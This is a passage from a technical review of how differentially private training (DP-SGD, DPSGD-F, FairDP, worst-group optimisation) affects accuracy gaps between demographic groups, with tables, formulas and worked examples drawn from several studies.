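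Santana de Oliveira and colleagues suggest that clipping and noise may keep the model from overfitting, but they present this only as a hypothesis.

The evidence for their main claim is weaker than these counts suggest. Demelius and colleagues re-analysed the published results and found that reusing settings had significantly widened the AUC difference on only two of the five datasets, Adult and ACS Income. Tuning removed that harm on ACS Income but not on Adult, and the other three datasets had no significant harm to remove.

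Some subgroups are also tiny. Only 60 American Indian women appear in the Adult test data, and few of them are likely to have high incomes. The tuned model's equalized odds difference on Adult was exactly 0.8 in all ten runs, probably because one group's error rate depended on a few people.

### A retest on six datasets

Demelius and colleagues repeated the test with only two groups per dataset and ε = 5 for every private model. They compared men with women on Adult, LSAC and Compas. On ACS Employment, they compared people who have difficulty seeing, about 2% of the sample, with everyone else. On the other two datasets, they compared people with and without eyeglasses (CelebA) and the digits 2 and 8 (unbalanced MNIST).

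For Adult, LSAC and Compas, they tried all 384 combinations of learning rate, batch size, training length, activation function, optimiser and clipping bound. For the three larger datasets, they tried 150 random combinations. The DP-SGD model with reused settings had the same settings as the best non-private model, except for the clipping bound, which was the best of three values. The table shows accuracy in percent and, in brackets, the difference between the two groups in percentage points.

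| Dataset | Non-private | DP-SGD, reused settings | DP-SGD, tuned | DPSGD-Global-Adapt, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85.6 (11.3) | 84.9 (12.0) | 85.3 (11.8) | 85.6 (11.5) |
| LSAC | 85.8 (2.0) | 82.4 (2.2) | 83.0 (–) | 83.0 (1.8) |
| Compas | 65.3 (4.9) | 54.6 (11.5) | 64.8 (2.7) | 64.6 (2.6) |
| ACS Employment | 83.3 (0.8) | 83.2 (0.5) | 83.3 (0.7) | 83.3 (0.4) |
| CelebA | 96.1 (5.4) | 93.8 (9.1) | 94.4 (9.3) | 94.6 (8.0) |
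| MNIST | 97.8 (8.8) | 89.8 (33.4) | 91.9 (36.3) | 92.3 (25.6) |

One cell is blank because the published figure for LSAC, 9.2 points, is probably a misprint. It contradicts the improvement the paper reports for the same model.

Tuning significantly raised DP-SGD's overall accuracy on all six datasets, but it significantly narrowed the accuracy difference only on Adult (by 0.2 points), LSAC and Compas. On CelebA and MNIST, where privacy had also widened the difference, tuning did not narrow it at all.

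Compas is the only dataset on which tuning eliminated the extra accuracy difference that DP-SGD introduced. The model with reused settings had barely learned the task on this dataset. It was 54.6% accurate, while predicting that nobody would be re-arrested would be right for about 52% of people. That prediction is right more often for women than for men because a smaller share of the women were re-arrested. Tuning therefore seems to have eliminated the extra difference mainly by getting the model to learn more of the task.

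The result also depends on the comparison model's clipping bound. When Demelius and colleagues gave the model with reused settings its worst clipping bound instead of its best, tuning narrowed the accuracy difference on Adult, Compas and ACS Employment, but no longer on LSAC. They used five runs for each comparison and did not correct for the many significance tests, so a few significant results may be due to chance.

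### Disagreement between measures

A wider gap on one measure did not reliably come with a wider gap on another. With reused settings, DP-SGD widened the accuracy difference but not the AUC difference on Adult, while on ACS Employment it widened only the AUC difference. Comparing groups only by AUC, as Santana de Oliveira and colleagues did, would have missed the wider accuracy gap on Adult.

AUC and accuracy can diverge because AUC depends only on how a model ranks people, while accuracy also depends on the cut-off between a positive and a negative prediction. If private training lowered every woman's score by the same amount, the ranking among women would not change and neither would their AUC. But some women's scores would drop below the cut-off, and the accuracy for women could fall.

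Demelius and colleagues also compared models across all the settings they tried, not only the best ones. More accurate private models usually had smaller accuracy differences, and the most accurate ones had similar differences. Settings chosen for non-private accuracy gave much more erratic results. Tuning for private accuracy is therefore worthwhile because it makes the accuracy difference more predictable, but the difference can still be large. Also tuning for fairness seemed to offer little further gain, and it would require group labels.

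The search included only batches of 256 and 512 examples and clipping bounds no higher than 1, although much larger batches often help private training. A wider search might have found better private models, particularly on MNIST, where accuracy remained six points below the non-private level.

### DPSGD-Global-Adapt after tuning

Demelius and colleagues ran the same searches for DPSGD-Global-Adapt, which scales most gradients by a common factor. Their comparison was fairer than that of Esipova and colleagues, who used an untuned DP-SGD baseline. With both methods tuned for accuracy, they report a significantly smaller accuracy difference for DPSGD-Global-Adapt than for DP-SGD only on CelebA and MNIST. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the improvement on Adult would also pass their significance test, but it was only 0.3 points.

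On MNIST, the accuracy difference between the two digits fell substantially, from 36.3 to 25.6 points, but was still almost three times the non-private difference. On CelebA, the difference fell from 9.3 to 8.0 points, which reversed about a third of the increase under tuned DP-SGD.

Tuned and untuned comparisons showed little consistency. Without tuning, the method narrowed the accuracy difference on Adult and CelebA but not on MNIST. Across the full range of settings, it usually did better than DP-SGD on Adult, CelebA and ACS Employment. On Compas it mostly made no difference and sometimes lowered accuracy.

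The method is equivalent to DP-SGD with a moving clipping bound and a rescaled learning rate. Even its gain on MNIST may therefore come from using a clipping bound above 1, the maximum for DP-SGD in this search, rather than from a new way of treating gradients.

### Why tuning leaks information

Each of these searches used the data many times, but the ε of 5 in the retest covers only one training run. The chosen settings can reveal who was in the data. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, showed this with a simple classifier trained on 40 points. One setting, α, controlled how heavily the classifier penalised errors. When they added eight outliers, accuracy peaked at an α of about 8, whereas without the outliers, raising α lowered accuracy. Anyone who knew the published α could therefore guess whether the outliers were in the data.

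Reusing settings from a non-private model can also reveal private information. The non-private search has no privacy guarantee, so the ε of the final training run does not account for whatever the settings reveal.

Publishing the best model from several private trials can lose more privacy than any single trial. Suppose a developer runs m private trials, and removing one person's record makes each trial e^ε times as likely to produce a poor model. The best model is poor only if all m trials produce poor models, so removing the record makes that outcome e^{mε} times as likely. Papernot and Steinke confirm that the total privacy loss can reach mε. For 384 trials at ε = 5, adding the losses gives a total of 1,920, before counting repeated training for cross-validation.

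Their solution is to make the number of trials random:

1. Draw a number K from a suitable probability distribution, without looking at the data.
2. For each of K trials, pick one combination of settings at random and train a model with DP-SGD.
3. Publish the best model and its settings, and keep the other results and K secret.

A poor result is now weaker evidence about any one person, because it may only mean that K was small. If each trial satisfies ε-differential privacy with δ = 0, the whole search satisfies it with

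$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}}=(2+\eta)\,\varepsilon,$$

where η is greater than −1 and describes the shape of the distribution of K. A geometric distribution has η = 1 and triples ε. A logarithmic distribution has η = 0 and only doubles it, however many trials the developer expects to run. DP-SGD has a positive δ, so it needs a more complicated version of the bound, which grows with the logarithm of the expected number of trials. Ponomareva and colleagues compare this with the standard ways of adding up a fixed number of trials, where the privacy cost grows at best with the square root of that number.

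In exchange, the developer gives up some control over the search. If the number of trials follows a logarithmic distribution with an average of about 21, there is a 21% chance of running only one. The number varies less under a Poisson distribution, which gave the best balance of privacy and accuracy when Papernot and Steinke tuned the learning rate of an MNIST classifier. The bounds also apply only to random search, not to methods that use earlier results to choose the next trial.

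Santana de Oliveira and colleagues tried to account for the privacy loss from their search. They assigned an ε of 20 to cross-validation, 2 to the search and 5 to the final model, for a total of 27. At that value, one person's record could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of more than 500 billion, so the formal guarantee means very little. The 2 comes from a theorem by Papernot and Steinke about searches that run a random number of randomly chosen trials, but Santana de Oliveira and colleagues also describe their search as an exhaustive grid, which the theorem does not cover.

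Demelius and colleagues did not use private tuning, but they expect it would have given similar results, because settings with similar private accuracy had similar accuracy differences. They also cite experiments in which attackers learned far less from tuning than the bounds allow. Ponomareva and colleagues describe private tuning as still "in its infancy".

### Starting from a publicly trained model

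Public pretraining reduces how much a model has to learn from noisy gradients. The developer first trains a network on public data without privacy, then fine-tunes it on the private data with DP-SGD. The starting parameters do not depend on the private data, so they add nothing to its privacy loss. Pretraining could help small groups in particular, because the network already recognises general features such as edges and shapes and does not have to learn them from a few examples whose gradients are clipped.

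Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) make the strongest case for this approach in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*. They pretrained a network with 72 million parameters on 14 million ordinary photographs from ImageNet-21K, then fine-tuned it to detect signs of disease in two collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert (224,000 images) and MIMIC-CXR (377,000). They also used batches of 4,096 images, averaged the parameters over recent training steps, and chose a network designed to work without batch normalisation, a common component that DP-SGD cannot use.

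| Dataset | AUC without privacy | AUC at ε = 8 | AUC at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.900 | 0.892 | 0.863 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.811 | 0.795 | 0.764 |

Berrada and colleagues measured each patient group's disparity as the AUC for all patients minus the group's AUC, and compared private with non-private models, averaging over 20 runs. On MIMIC-CXR, they grouped patients by sex, age, race and type of insurance, and by combinations of sex with age or race. At ε = 8, disparities were not systematically larger in the private models than in the non-private ones. The change in disparity with private training was close to zero on average for both small and large groups, but it varied more among the small groups. On CheXpert, which records only age and sex, the change had no statistically detectable relation to group size.

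On MIMIC-CXR, the largest disparities between age groups and between insurance groups were smaller in private models than in non-private ones, but the largest disparities between racial groups and between the sexes were greater. The maximum disparity also shrank as ε rose from 0.5 to 8, so stronger privacy came with somewhat less equal results. The conclusion that private training need not make disparities worse holds for the average group, but not for every comparison.

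A medical model with equal AUCs across groups can still miss disease more often in one group than in another once a hospital chooses the cut-off above which it treats an X-ray as abnormal. Berrada and colleagues chose AUC to separate the effect of training from the choice of cut-off, and they recommend checking several measures before using such a model.

They also treated every image as a separate record, so a patient with several X-rays has weaker protection than the stated ε suggests. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, so it doesn't protect people whose photographs or writing appear in the pretraining data, even if they never expected anyone to use that material for training.

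### Whether low accuracy explains the gap

Berrada and colleagues propose more broadly that accuracy is less equal in private models mainly because it is lower overall. On CIFAR-10 without pretraining, their private model at ε = 8 reached 81% accuracy and a non-private one 93%, and accuracy varied more between classes in the private model. When they stopped a non-private model early, at about 80% accuracy, its accuracy on its worst class was about as low as the private model's. Throughout training, the private models did at least as well on the worst class as non-private models with the same overall accuracy.

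If this explanation is right, pretraining, tuning, more data and anything else that raises private accuracy should also reduce the disparity. This prediction matches the general pattern that Demelius and colleagues found across settings. But tuning raised accuracy on CelebA and MNIST without narrowing the accuracy difference, so higher accuracy does not reliably reduce the disparity.

The comparison also measures something different from the privacy cost gap. If a hospital adopts private training and its predictions for a patient become less accurate, that patient is still worse off, even if a weaker non-private model would have been equally inaccurate for them.

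Small classes are an exception. When Berrada and colleagues cut the number of cat images to about 500, 10% of the usual number, the private model reached roughly 75% accuracy overall but never predicted "cat". With half or a quarter of the cat images, its results were comparable to those of non-private models with similar accuracy. There seems to be a class size below which a private model never predicts the class, and they acknowledge that this threshold is unknown for real data. They did not test whether pretraining would have lowered it.

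They also found that accuracy differences between classes can vary a lot from run to run. Across 50 private models per privacy level, the worst class was not always the same. Some models labelled too few images as cats and others too many, whereas non-private models of similar accuracy were much more stable. Averaging the parameters over training steps removed much of this variation. In experiments that measured a few private models without this averaging, some of what looked like a lasting disadvantage for a class may therefore have been random variation.

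### When the public data differ from the private data

Xu and Chen used their feature-to-noise theory to study when pretraining fails, in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*. In this part of the analysis, each of two classes has one feature, both of the same length, and a pretrained network has learned both. The private data contain the same features rotated by an angle θ. The test loss after T steps of private fine-tuning is at most

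$$e^{-\Omega\left(\Lambda\|u\|^2T/m\right)}\tilde L\;+\;O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt d}{\sqrt n\,\Lambda}\right)\;+\;O\!\left(\frac{m\sqrt d\,\sigma_n}{\Lambda\|u\|}\right).$$

The symbols mean the same as in the earlier bound for training from scratch, except that L̃ is now the loss of the pretrained network before fine-tuning. Only L̃ depends on the angle. Pretraining therefore helps by giving the model a better starting point, which matters because the privacy budget limits the number of steps.

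Leaving out the background noise in the images, the starting loss is

$$\tilde L\approx\tfrac12\ln\!\big(1+e^{-a\cos\theta}\big)+\tfrac12\ln\!\big(1+e^{a(\sin\theta-\cos\theta)}\big),$$

where a measures how strongly the network learned the features. Each half comes from one class. With a = 4, the loss is about 0.02 with no rotation, 0.37 at 45 degrees and 1.23 at 67.5 degrees. A network that guesses between two classes has a loss of about 0.69, so at the largest of these angles the pretrained network starts off worse than an untrained one. It makes confident mistakes, because the rotated feature of one class now resembles the original feature of the other.

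At 67.5 degrees, the starting loss is about 0.20 for one class and 2.27 for the other, a difference hidden by the average. The same change in the data can therefore make pretraining useful for one class and harmful for the other. Something similar could happen to groups of people if the public data resemble some groups much more than others. Xu and Chen cite an estimate that more than 45% of ImageNet's images come from the United States and only 3% from China and India together.

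To test the theory, they pretrained networks on the ordinary training images of CIFAR-10 and MNIST. They then rotated the test images, used some for private fine-tuning and measured accuracy on the rest.

| Network and data | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 66% | 43% | 37% |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 70% | 59% | 51% | 49% |
| MNIST | 99% | 97% | 94% | 94% |

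The larger network gained the most accuracy from pretraining and also lost the most when the images were rotated. Xu and Chen measured only overall accuracy, not how the decline varied between classes or groups. They also did not train a network from scratch on the same rotated images, so the test shows that pretraining became less useful but not that it became harmful.

The size and variety of the datasets may explain why this result differs from the success on chest X-rays, which look nothing like ordinary photographs. Berrada and colleagues pretrained on 14 million varied images and fine-tuned on more than 200,000, while the rotation test used a small pretraining set of upright images and fewer than 10,000 images for fine-tuning. Broad pretraining probably produces features that transfer more easily, and more private data give the model a better chance to correct those that transfer poorly.

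### When to stop training

Zhang and colleagues proposed early stopping in 2021 to balance accuracy, fairness and privacy. A shorter run has a smaller ε at the same noise level, or needs less noise at each step for the same ε.

Stopping early may help or hurt small groups. In the two-layer theory, a short run may end before the model has learned rare or weak features, but a long run adds noise, which hurts small groups more than large ones. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Berrada and colleagues, accuracy on the worst class rose with overall accuracy during training, so stopping early would have lowered both.

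To find a good stopping point, the developer has to test the model repeatedly on a validation set, a separate collection of examples. If that set contains private records, the choice of when to stop leaks information about them. Demelius and colleagues excluded Zhang and colleagues' method from their comparison because it would require a public validation set.

Public validation sets are hard to find for the sensitive data that call for private training. To compare accuracy across groups, a set also needs group labels and enough people from the smallest group. If a group has 80 people and the model's true accuracy on it is 80%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. A developer could instead use private records and add noise to the number of correct predictions. But noise with a standard deviation of 10 would add error with a standard deviation of 12.5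 percentage points to that group's measured accuracy, and each further check would increase the privacy loss.

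## Clipping and penalties set separately for each group

Tuning and pretraining keep one clipping rule for everyone, so a group with large gradients can still lose most of its influence. If the training data record each example's group, an algorithm can set a higher clipping bound for some groups than for others, as Xu and colleagues do in DPSGD-F. Tran and colleagues keep a single bound but add terms to the training loss that penalize unequal harm across groups. Both methods need group labels during training, but the finished model does not.

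### How DPSGD-F sets the bounds

DPSGD-F adds a round of counting to each DP-SGD step:

1. Draw a batch of b examples and compute each one's gradient.
2. In each group k, count the gradients longer than a base bound C₀ (call this m_k) and the remaining ones (o_k).
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₁ to every count. The noisy size of group k is then b̃_k = m̃_k + õ_k, and m̃ is the sum of the m̃_k over all groups.
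4. Give group k the clipping bound

$$C_k=C_0\left(1+\frac{\tilde m_k/\tilde b_k}{\tilde m/b}\right).$$

5. Clip each gradient to its own group's bound, add noise with standard deviation σ₂ · max C_k to every coordinate of the sum, and update the model.

The fraction in step 4 compares how often the group's gradients exceed C₀ with how often the whole batch's do. Xu and colleagues would have preferred to use each group's average gradient length, but a private version of that average would be impractical because unclipped gradients have no maximum length. The counts are easier to make private because one person changes them by at most 1.

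The counts use little of the privacy budget for the same reason as in DPSGD-Global-Adapt. Xu and colleagues set σ₁ to ten times σ₂, which used only about 0.01 of the total ε. They offset this by training for 19 fewer steps out of roughly 12,800 on unbalanced MNIST.

### A worked step

Take a made-up batch of 250 with C₀ = 1, and ignore the noise on the counts.

| | Group A | Group B | Whole batch |
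|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Longer than C₀ | 40 | 35 | 75 |
| Fraction longer | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Clipping bound | 1.67 | 3.33 | – |

The noise has to hide any single person's contribution, including that of someone in group B whose gradient has length 3.33. Its standard deviation is therefore 3.33σ₂, compared with σ₂ under DP-SGD with a bound of 1. This noise is added to the whole update, so group A also gets 3.33 times the noise, although its bound is only 1.67 times as high.

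Before noise is added to the counts, the clipping bounds in any batch average exactly 2C₀ per example. The largest bound is therefore at least 2C₀, so DPSGD-F adds at least twice as much noise as DP-SGD with bound C₀. If gradients exceed C₀ equally often in every group, DPSGD-F is the same as DP-SGD with bound 2C₀.

In the earlier example of 90 majority gradients of (1, 0) and 10 minority gradients of (0, 10), the bounds are 1 and 11. Nothing gets clipped, and the average keeps its true direction, (0.9, 1.0). But the noise is 11 times as large as with a bound of 1 for everyone, and the result is identical to DP-SGD with a bound of 11 for everyone. With σ₂ = 1, the majority's signal falls from 90 times the noise to about 8 times, and the minority's from 10 times to about 9. No group's signal-to-noise ratio can rise in a single step, because the noise grows at least as fast as the group's own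 bound. Any benefit must come from a better balance between groups or from longer steps.

When several groups have long gradients, DPSGD-F has a different effect from raising the clipping bound for everyone. In the table's batch, a gradient of length 5 is clipped to 1.67 in group A and 3.33 in group B. A group B member with a gradient this long therefore has twice the influence of a group A member with an equally long one, whereas a single bound would give both the same influence.

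### The original experiments

Xu and colleagues compared DPSGD-F with DP-SGD and with a simple reweighting method, which multiplies each clipped gradient by a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. They used a convolutional network on MNIST and logistic regression on the census data. They also drew a balanced sample from Adult and an unbalanced one from Dutch. The last three columns show how many percentage points of accuracy each private method lost.

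| Data | Group | Training and test records | Non-private accuracy (%) | DP-SGD | Reweighting | DPSGD-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, balanced (ε = 6.23) | Digit 2 | 5,958 | 99.3 | 8.5 | 8.9 | 3.4 |
| | Digit 8 | 5,851 | 99.2 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| MNIST, unbalanced (ε = 6.55) | Digit 2 | 5,958 | 99.0 | 7.1 | 15.1 | 2.8 |
| | Digit 8 | 500 | 92.9 | 68.1 | 15.1 | 4.3 |
| Adult, balanced (ε = 3.99) | Men | 14,000 | 74.8 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
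| | Women | 14,000 | 89.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Adult, full (ε = 3.1) | Men | 30,527 | 76.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 2.9 |
| | Women | 14,695 | 91.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Dutch, full (ε = 2.66) | Men | 30,273 | 80.1 | 15.3 | 15.5 | 1.6 |
| | Women | 30,147 | 77.4 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Dutch, unbalanced (ε = 3.29) | Men | 30,000 | 83.4 | 8.6 | 14.2 | 2.8 |
| | Women | 10,000 | 70.6 | 24.0 | −2.5 | 4.4 |

(The MNIST counts are training images only.)

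DPSGD-F lost less accuracy than DP-SGD for every group shown. Reweighting equalised the accuracy losses on unbalanced MNIST, but partly by doubling the loss for the digit 2. Because 8s are rare in this dataset, each image of an 8 gets a weight of about 11, and the noise must grow by the same factor. On the unbalanced Dutch sample, reweighting overcorrected, raising accuracy for women and lowering it by 14 points for men.

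Group size may also affect which group loses more accuracy. In the Dutch results, men lost more when the groups were equal in size, but women lost far more when there were three times as many men. Tran and colleagues varied the ratio of group sizes in three datasets and saw little change in excessive risk. The Dutch results are not strong evidence against that finding, because DP-SGD scored only about 47% on women in the unbalanced sample. Random guessing between two classes would score about 50%, so something other than group size had probably gone wrong.

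The DP-SGD baseline was also weak on MNIST. It reached 25% accuracy on the rare digit 8, well below the 77% that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov got with a higher learning rate. DPSGD-F still did clearly better than either, at 89%.

Some of the improvement comes simply from higher bounds. On balanced MNIST there was little inequality to remove, yet DPSGD-F more than halved the loss on the 2. Xu and colleagues checked for this on the unbalanced data by raising DP-SGD's single bound:

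| Method | Loss on digit 2 (points) | Loss on digit 8 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, C = 1 | 7.1 | 68.1 |
| DP-SGD, C = 2 | 4.3 | 32.9 |
| DP-SGD, C = 3 | 2.3 | 20.1 |
| DP-SGD, C = 4 | 1.9 | 13.8 |
| DP-SGD, C = 5 | 1.5 | 11.0 |
| DPSGD-F, C₀ = 1 | 2.8 | 4.3 |

The highest group bound in DPSGD-F was about 3, so the fairest comparison is with a common bound of C = 3, which adds about the same noise. Accuracy on the digit 8 fell 16 points less with DPSGD-F, and accuracy on the 2 fell only half a point more. This is the paper's best evidence that separate bounds have a benefit that a higher common bound does not. It isn't conclusive, because the accuracy loss on the 8 was still shrinking at C = 5, the highest bound tried, and every run used the same learning rate.

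### What "no disparate impact" rests on

Xu and colleagues write that with DPSGD-F, differential privacy has "no disparate impact" on the groups' accuracy. They define this as "equality of privacy impact", which means that every group loses the same amount of accuracy to differential privacy. In their experiments, they accept differences between the groups' losses up to a set tolerance, such as 5 percentage points.

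No theorem shows that the trained model meets this definition, with or without the tolerance, and Xu and colleagues call the algorithm a heuristic. They bound a group's gradient error within one batch, but the formula for C_k does not follow from that bound. Minimising the error bound would set each group's clipping bound at a particular quantile of the group's gradient lengths, which DPSGD-F never estimates. The privacy guarantee does have a proof, which holds because the noise is large enough for the largest clipping bound.

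The claim therefore depends on the measured accuracies, for which Xu and colleagues give no margins of error. All the gaps they report for DPSGD-F are under 2 points, well within the 5-point tolerance. But that tolerance is generous, since ordinary DP-SGD also meets it on both versions of Adult, with gaps of 3.5 and 4.6 points, even though the paper presents Adult as a case of disparate impact.

Esipova and colleagues only partly reproduced this result. In their comparison with global scaling, DPSGD-F failed the 5-point test on both unbalanced MNIST and CelebA. Their DP-SGD baseline on MNIST was about as inaccurate on the digit 8 as Xu and colleagues' baseline, but DPSGD-F reached only 59% accuracy on that digit, compared with 89% in the original experiments. They used a smaller network, so the method seems to depend a good deal on the model. DPSGD-F also did poorly in later tests at ε =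 1, a stricter privacy guarantee than any in the original experiments.

### Separate updates and class weights

*FairDP* (Khang Tran, Fioretto and colleagues, 2023) gives every group its own private update. (Khang Tran is not the Cuong Tran who led the work on penalties.) At each step, the algorithm copies the current model once per group, trains each copy on a batch from that group alone with its own clipping and noise, and averages the copies with equal weight. A group with 1% of the data therefore counts as much in the average as one with 90%. Because the groups don't overlap, each person's data enters only one group's noisy update at each step.

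With a bound of 1, the 90-and-10 example gives an average update of (0.5, 0.5), almost the true direction. The update is again noisier, because the minority's noise is divided among only 10 examples. With a noise multiplier of 1, each coordinate of the combined update has a standard deviation of about 0.05, five times as much as under DP-SGD. The minority's signal is still about 10 times the noise, while the majority's falls from 90 times the noise to about 10.

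*Mitigating disparate impact on model accuracy in differentially private learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes FairDP, which treats private training as a bilevel programme, an optimisation problem with a second one nested inside it. During training, FairDP adjusts the influence of each class's examples, guided by a theoretical bound that weighs the bias from clipping against the variance from noise. The reasoning is similar to that behind DPSGD-F, but FairDP makes the adjustment part of the optimisation problem.

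Liu and colleagues report better accuracy and fairness than earlier methods on text and image datasets. They treat each class the model predicts as a group, so the method needs no protected attributes, but it does not directly help minorities whose members are spread across the classes.

### Penalising unequal harm

Tran and colleagues start from their formula for the harm that clipping and noise do to each group in one step. They change what the model is trained to minimise:

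$$\mathcal L(\theta;D)+\sum_a\Big(\gamma_1\,\big|\langle g_a-g,\;g-\bar g\rangle\big|+\gamma_2\,\big|\mathrm{Tr}(H_a)-\mathrm{Tr}(H)\big|\Big).$$

The symbols mean the same as in that formula, and H is the Hessian for all the data. The developer chooses the multipliers γ₁ and γ₂.

The γ₁ term measures the difference between the progress group a loses to clipping and the progress the population as a whole loses. In the 90-and-10 example, the minority loses 9 units of progress per unit of learning rate, the majority loses none and the population loses 0.9, so the penalties are 8.1 for the minority and 0.9 for the majority. The penalty doesn't change how clipping works, so it can only push the model towards parameters at which clipping harms the groups more equally.

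The γ₂ term does the same for noise, which does more harm to groups whose loss has sharper curvature. Calculating the term directly takes a lot of computation. For a network with 431,000 parameters, the trace uses only the 431,000 diagonal entries of the Hessian's roughly 186 billion, but training requires computing them for every group at every step and differentiating them again to reduce the penalty by gradient descent.

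Tran and colleagues therefore replace the trace with the average of 1 − Σf_k², the factor in their trace formula that grows as the model's predictions become less certain. This average can be computed from the predictions alone, but it omits the formula's other factor, the length of the input. Training can also shrink the difference in an undesirable way, by making the model less certain about the group it already serves well.

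The tests used a small network, a clipping bound of 0.1 and a noise multiplier of 5. On the bank telemarketing data, which was split into people under 60 and people 60 or older, suitable penalty multipliers narrowed the gap in excessive risk and lowered the risk for both groups. Setting both penalty multipliers to 1 reduced unfairness and improved the model in six of eight cases. Some of these cases compare red and white wines or male and female abalone rather than groups of people.

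Multipliers that are too small may do nothing, and ones that are too large can make the gap worse. The paper gives no method for choosing them. According to the paper, the penalties also slow training. Esipova and colleagues retested this method under the name FairLens and found that the privacy cost gap narrowed on the Dutch dataset but widened on Adult.

A more serious problem is that the stated privacy budget ε may not cover everything the algorithm learns from the data. The penalties depend on averages over whole groups and do not split into one term per person, so DP-SGD's per-example clipping does not directly apply to them. Tran and colleagues give no separate privacy accounting for these penalties.

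They also tried a much simpler remedy, standardising the input features separately within each group so that no group has longer inputs on average. This reduced both the excessive risk and the gap. But it requires knowing each person's group at prediction time, and the group means and variances are computed from private data.

### Small groups and noisy counts

DPSGD-F is least reliable for the groups that most need it. On unbalanced MNIST, a batch contains an average of 2.3 images of the digit 8, while the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 8. The group's noisy size is therefore negative in about 42% of steps. When this size is close to zero, the fraction m̃_k/b̃_k and the group's clipping bound can take almost any value.

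A negative bound would reverse the gradients it was applied to, and could leave them too long for the added noise to mask. The published algorithm has no rule for this case. Xu and colleagues report bounds of at most about 3, so their code may have limited the fraction, or the figures may be averages over many steps.

This problem looks fixable. The noisy counts can be forced into a sensible range and averaged over past steps without weakening the privacy guarantee, because neither operation uses the data again. Averaging over 100 steps would reduce the error in the digit's average count from 8 to 0.8, but the bounds would then respond more slowly to changes in the gradients.

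### Unequal treatment

Esipova and colleagues object that methods like DPSGD-F treat people differently because of their group. In the worked step, two people with identical gradients of length 5 have different influence on the model only because one is in group A and the other in group B. They also get different levels of privacy. The noise is set for group B, so at the gradient step a member of group A gets at least twice as much noise as a member of group B, relative to the most each can contribute. Xu and colleagues openly describe this difference in privacy and regard it as the purpose of the method, which gives more privacy to groups that lose little accuracy from it.

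The strength of the objection depends on whether equal treatment is required during training or only when the model is applied to people. Esipova and colleagues themselves note that disparate treatment usually concerns how a model is applied. A model trained with DPSGD-F gives the same prediction to two people with the same features, whatever their groups. Standardising inputs by group can give those two people different predictions, so the objection to that method is much stronger.

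A common bound also affects groups unequally, because it removes most of the influence of whichever group has large gradients. Still, if global scaling achieves a similar result without group labels, there is little reason to treat groups differently or take on the legal and privacy problems of holding the labels.

### Several attributes at once

All of these methods become harder to use when fairness concerns more than one attribute. Equalising the losses by sex and by race separately can still leave unequal losses between combinations of the two. For example, if there are equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and private training lowers accuracy by 10 points for white women and Black men but not for the others, the average loss is 5 points for each sex and each race.

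In *FairDP*, Tran and colleagues handle several attributes at once by treating each combination as a separate group. Two sexes and five racial categories give 10 groups, and adding four age bands would give 40. With 40 groups, a batch of 256 has about six people per group on average and far fewer in the smallest, so the counts in DPSGD-F would be mostly noise.

Separate updates for each group work no better. If one of 10 groups has a single member in the batch, that group's noise alone is about 26 times the noise DP-SGD would add for a batch of 256. Merging small groups would reduce the noise, but it would also hide the differences between them.

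## Optimising for the worst-off group

Most of the remedies so far are meant only to undo the accuracy losses caused by private training. Worst-group optimisation instead aims to maximise accuracy for the worst-off group, regardless of how accurate the non-private model was. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues equate this goal with the philosopher John Rawls's max-min criterion, which judges an arrangement by how well the worst-off fare.

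### The objective and the group weights

Because accuracy is not smooth, worst-group algorithms minimise the highest average loss of any group instead:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lambda\in\Delta}\;\sum_{g}\lambda_g L_g(\theta),\qquad L_g(\theta)=\frac1{n_g}\sum_{z\in D_g}\ell(z,\theta).$$

Here λ_g is the weight of group g, n_g is its number of training examples, and Δ contains every set of non-negative weights that add up to 1. For a fixed model, the sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss, so the inner maximum equals that group's loss. With equal weights, a group of 50 people counts as much as a group of 950.

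Training alternates between the model and the weights. The model takes k steps to reduce the weighted loss, and then the weights shift towards the groups with high losses:

$$\lambda_g\leftarrow\lambda_g\exp\!\Big(\eta_\lambda\,\frac{S_g+\mathcal N(0,\tau^2)}{b_g}\Big),$$

after which the algorithm rescales the weights to add up to 1. S_g is the sum of the losses on b_g examples from the group. The algorithm caps each loss at ζ, so one person can change the sum by at most ζ and the noise can hide the change. Suppose η_λ is 0.5 and two groups have average losses of 0.7 and 0.2. Each update then multiplies the ratio of their weights by about 1.28, and ten updates turn equal weights into a ratio of 12 to 1.

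The noise added to the summed loss has the same scale for every group, so it distorts the average loss most for the smallest group. In the MNIST experiments of Cairney-Leeming and colleagues, τ was about 90 to 145 and ζ was 1. With these values, the noise gives the average loss a standard error of 0.2 to 0.3 for the rare digit 8, which has 474 images, and 0.02 to 0.03 for a common digit.

The objective also doesn't account for how much the model can still improve on each group. If one group's outcomes are inherently hard to predict, its loss may stay the highest throughout training and keep drawing weight away from groups whose loss could still fall.

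### Why clipping defeats simple reweighting

A straightforward way to train on the weighted loss is to draw batches from the whole dataset and multiply each example's gradient by λ_g N/n_g, where N is the total number of examples. This factor is large for small groups, but clipping then removes much of the increase in their gradients.

In a dataset of 950 majority and 50 minority examples, equal group weights multiply each majority example's gradient by 0.526 and each minority example's by 10, so a minority example should have 19 times the influence of a majority example. If every gradient has length 0.5 before weighting, the weighted lengths are 0.263 and 5. Clipping at 1 leaves the majority gradients unchanged but shortens the minority gradients to 1, which reduces the ratio from 19 to 3.8. The two groups should have equal total influence, but after clipping the majority has five times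 as much as the minority. Reweighting still helps, because the majority would have 19 times as much under DP-SGD without weights.

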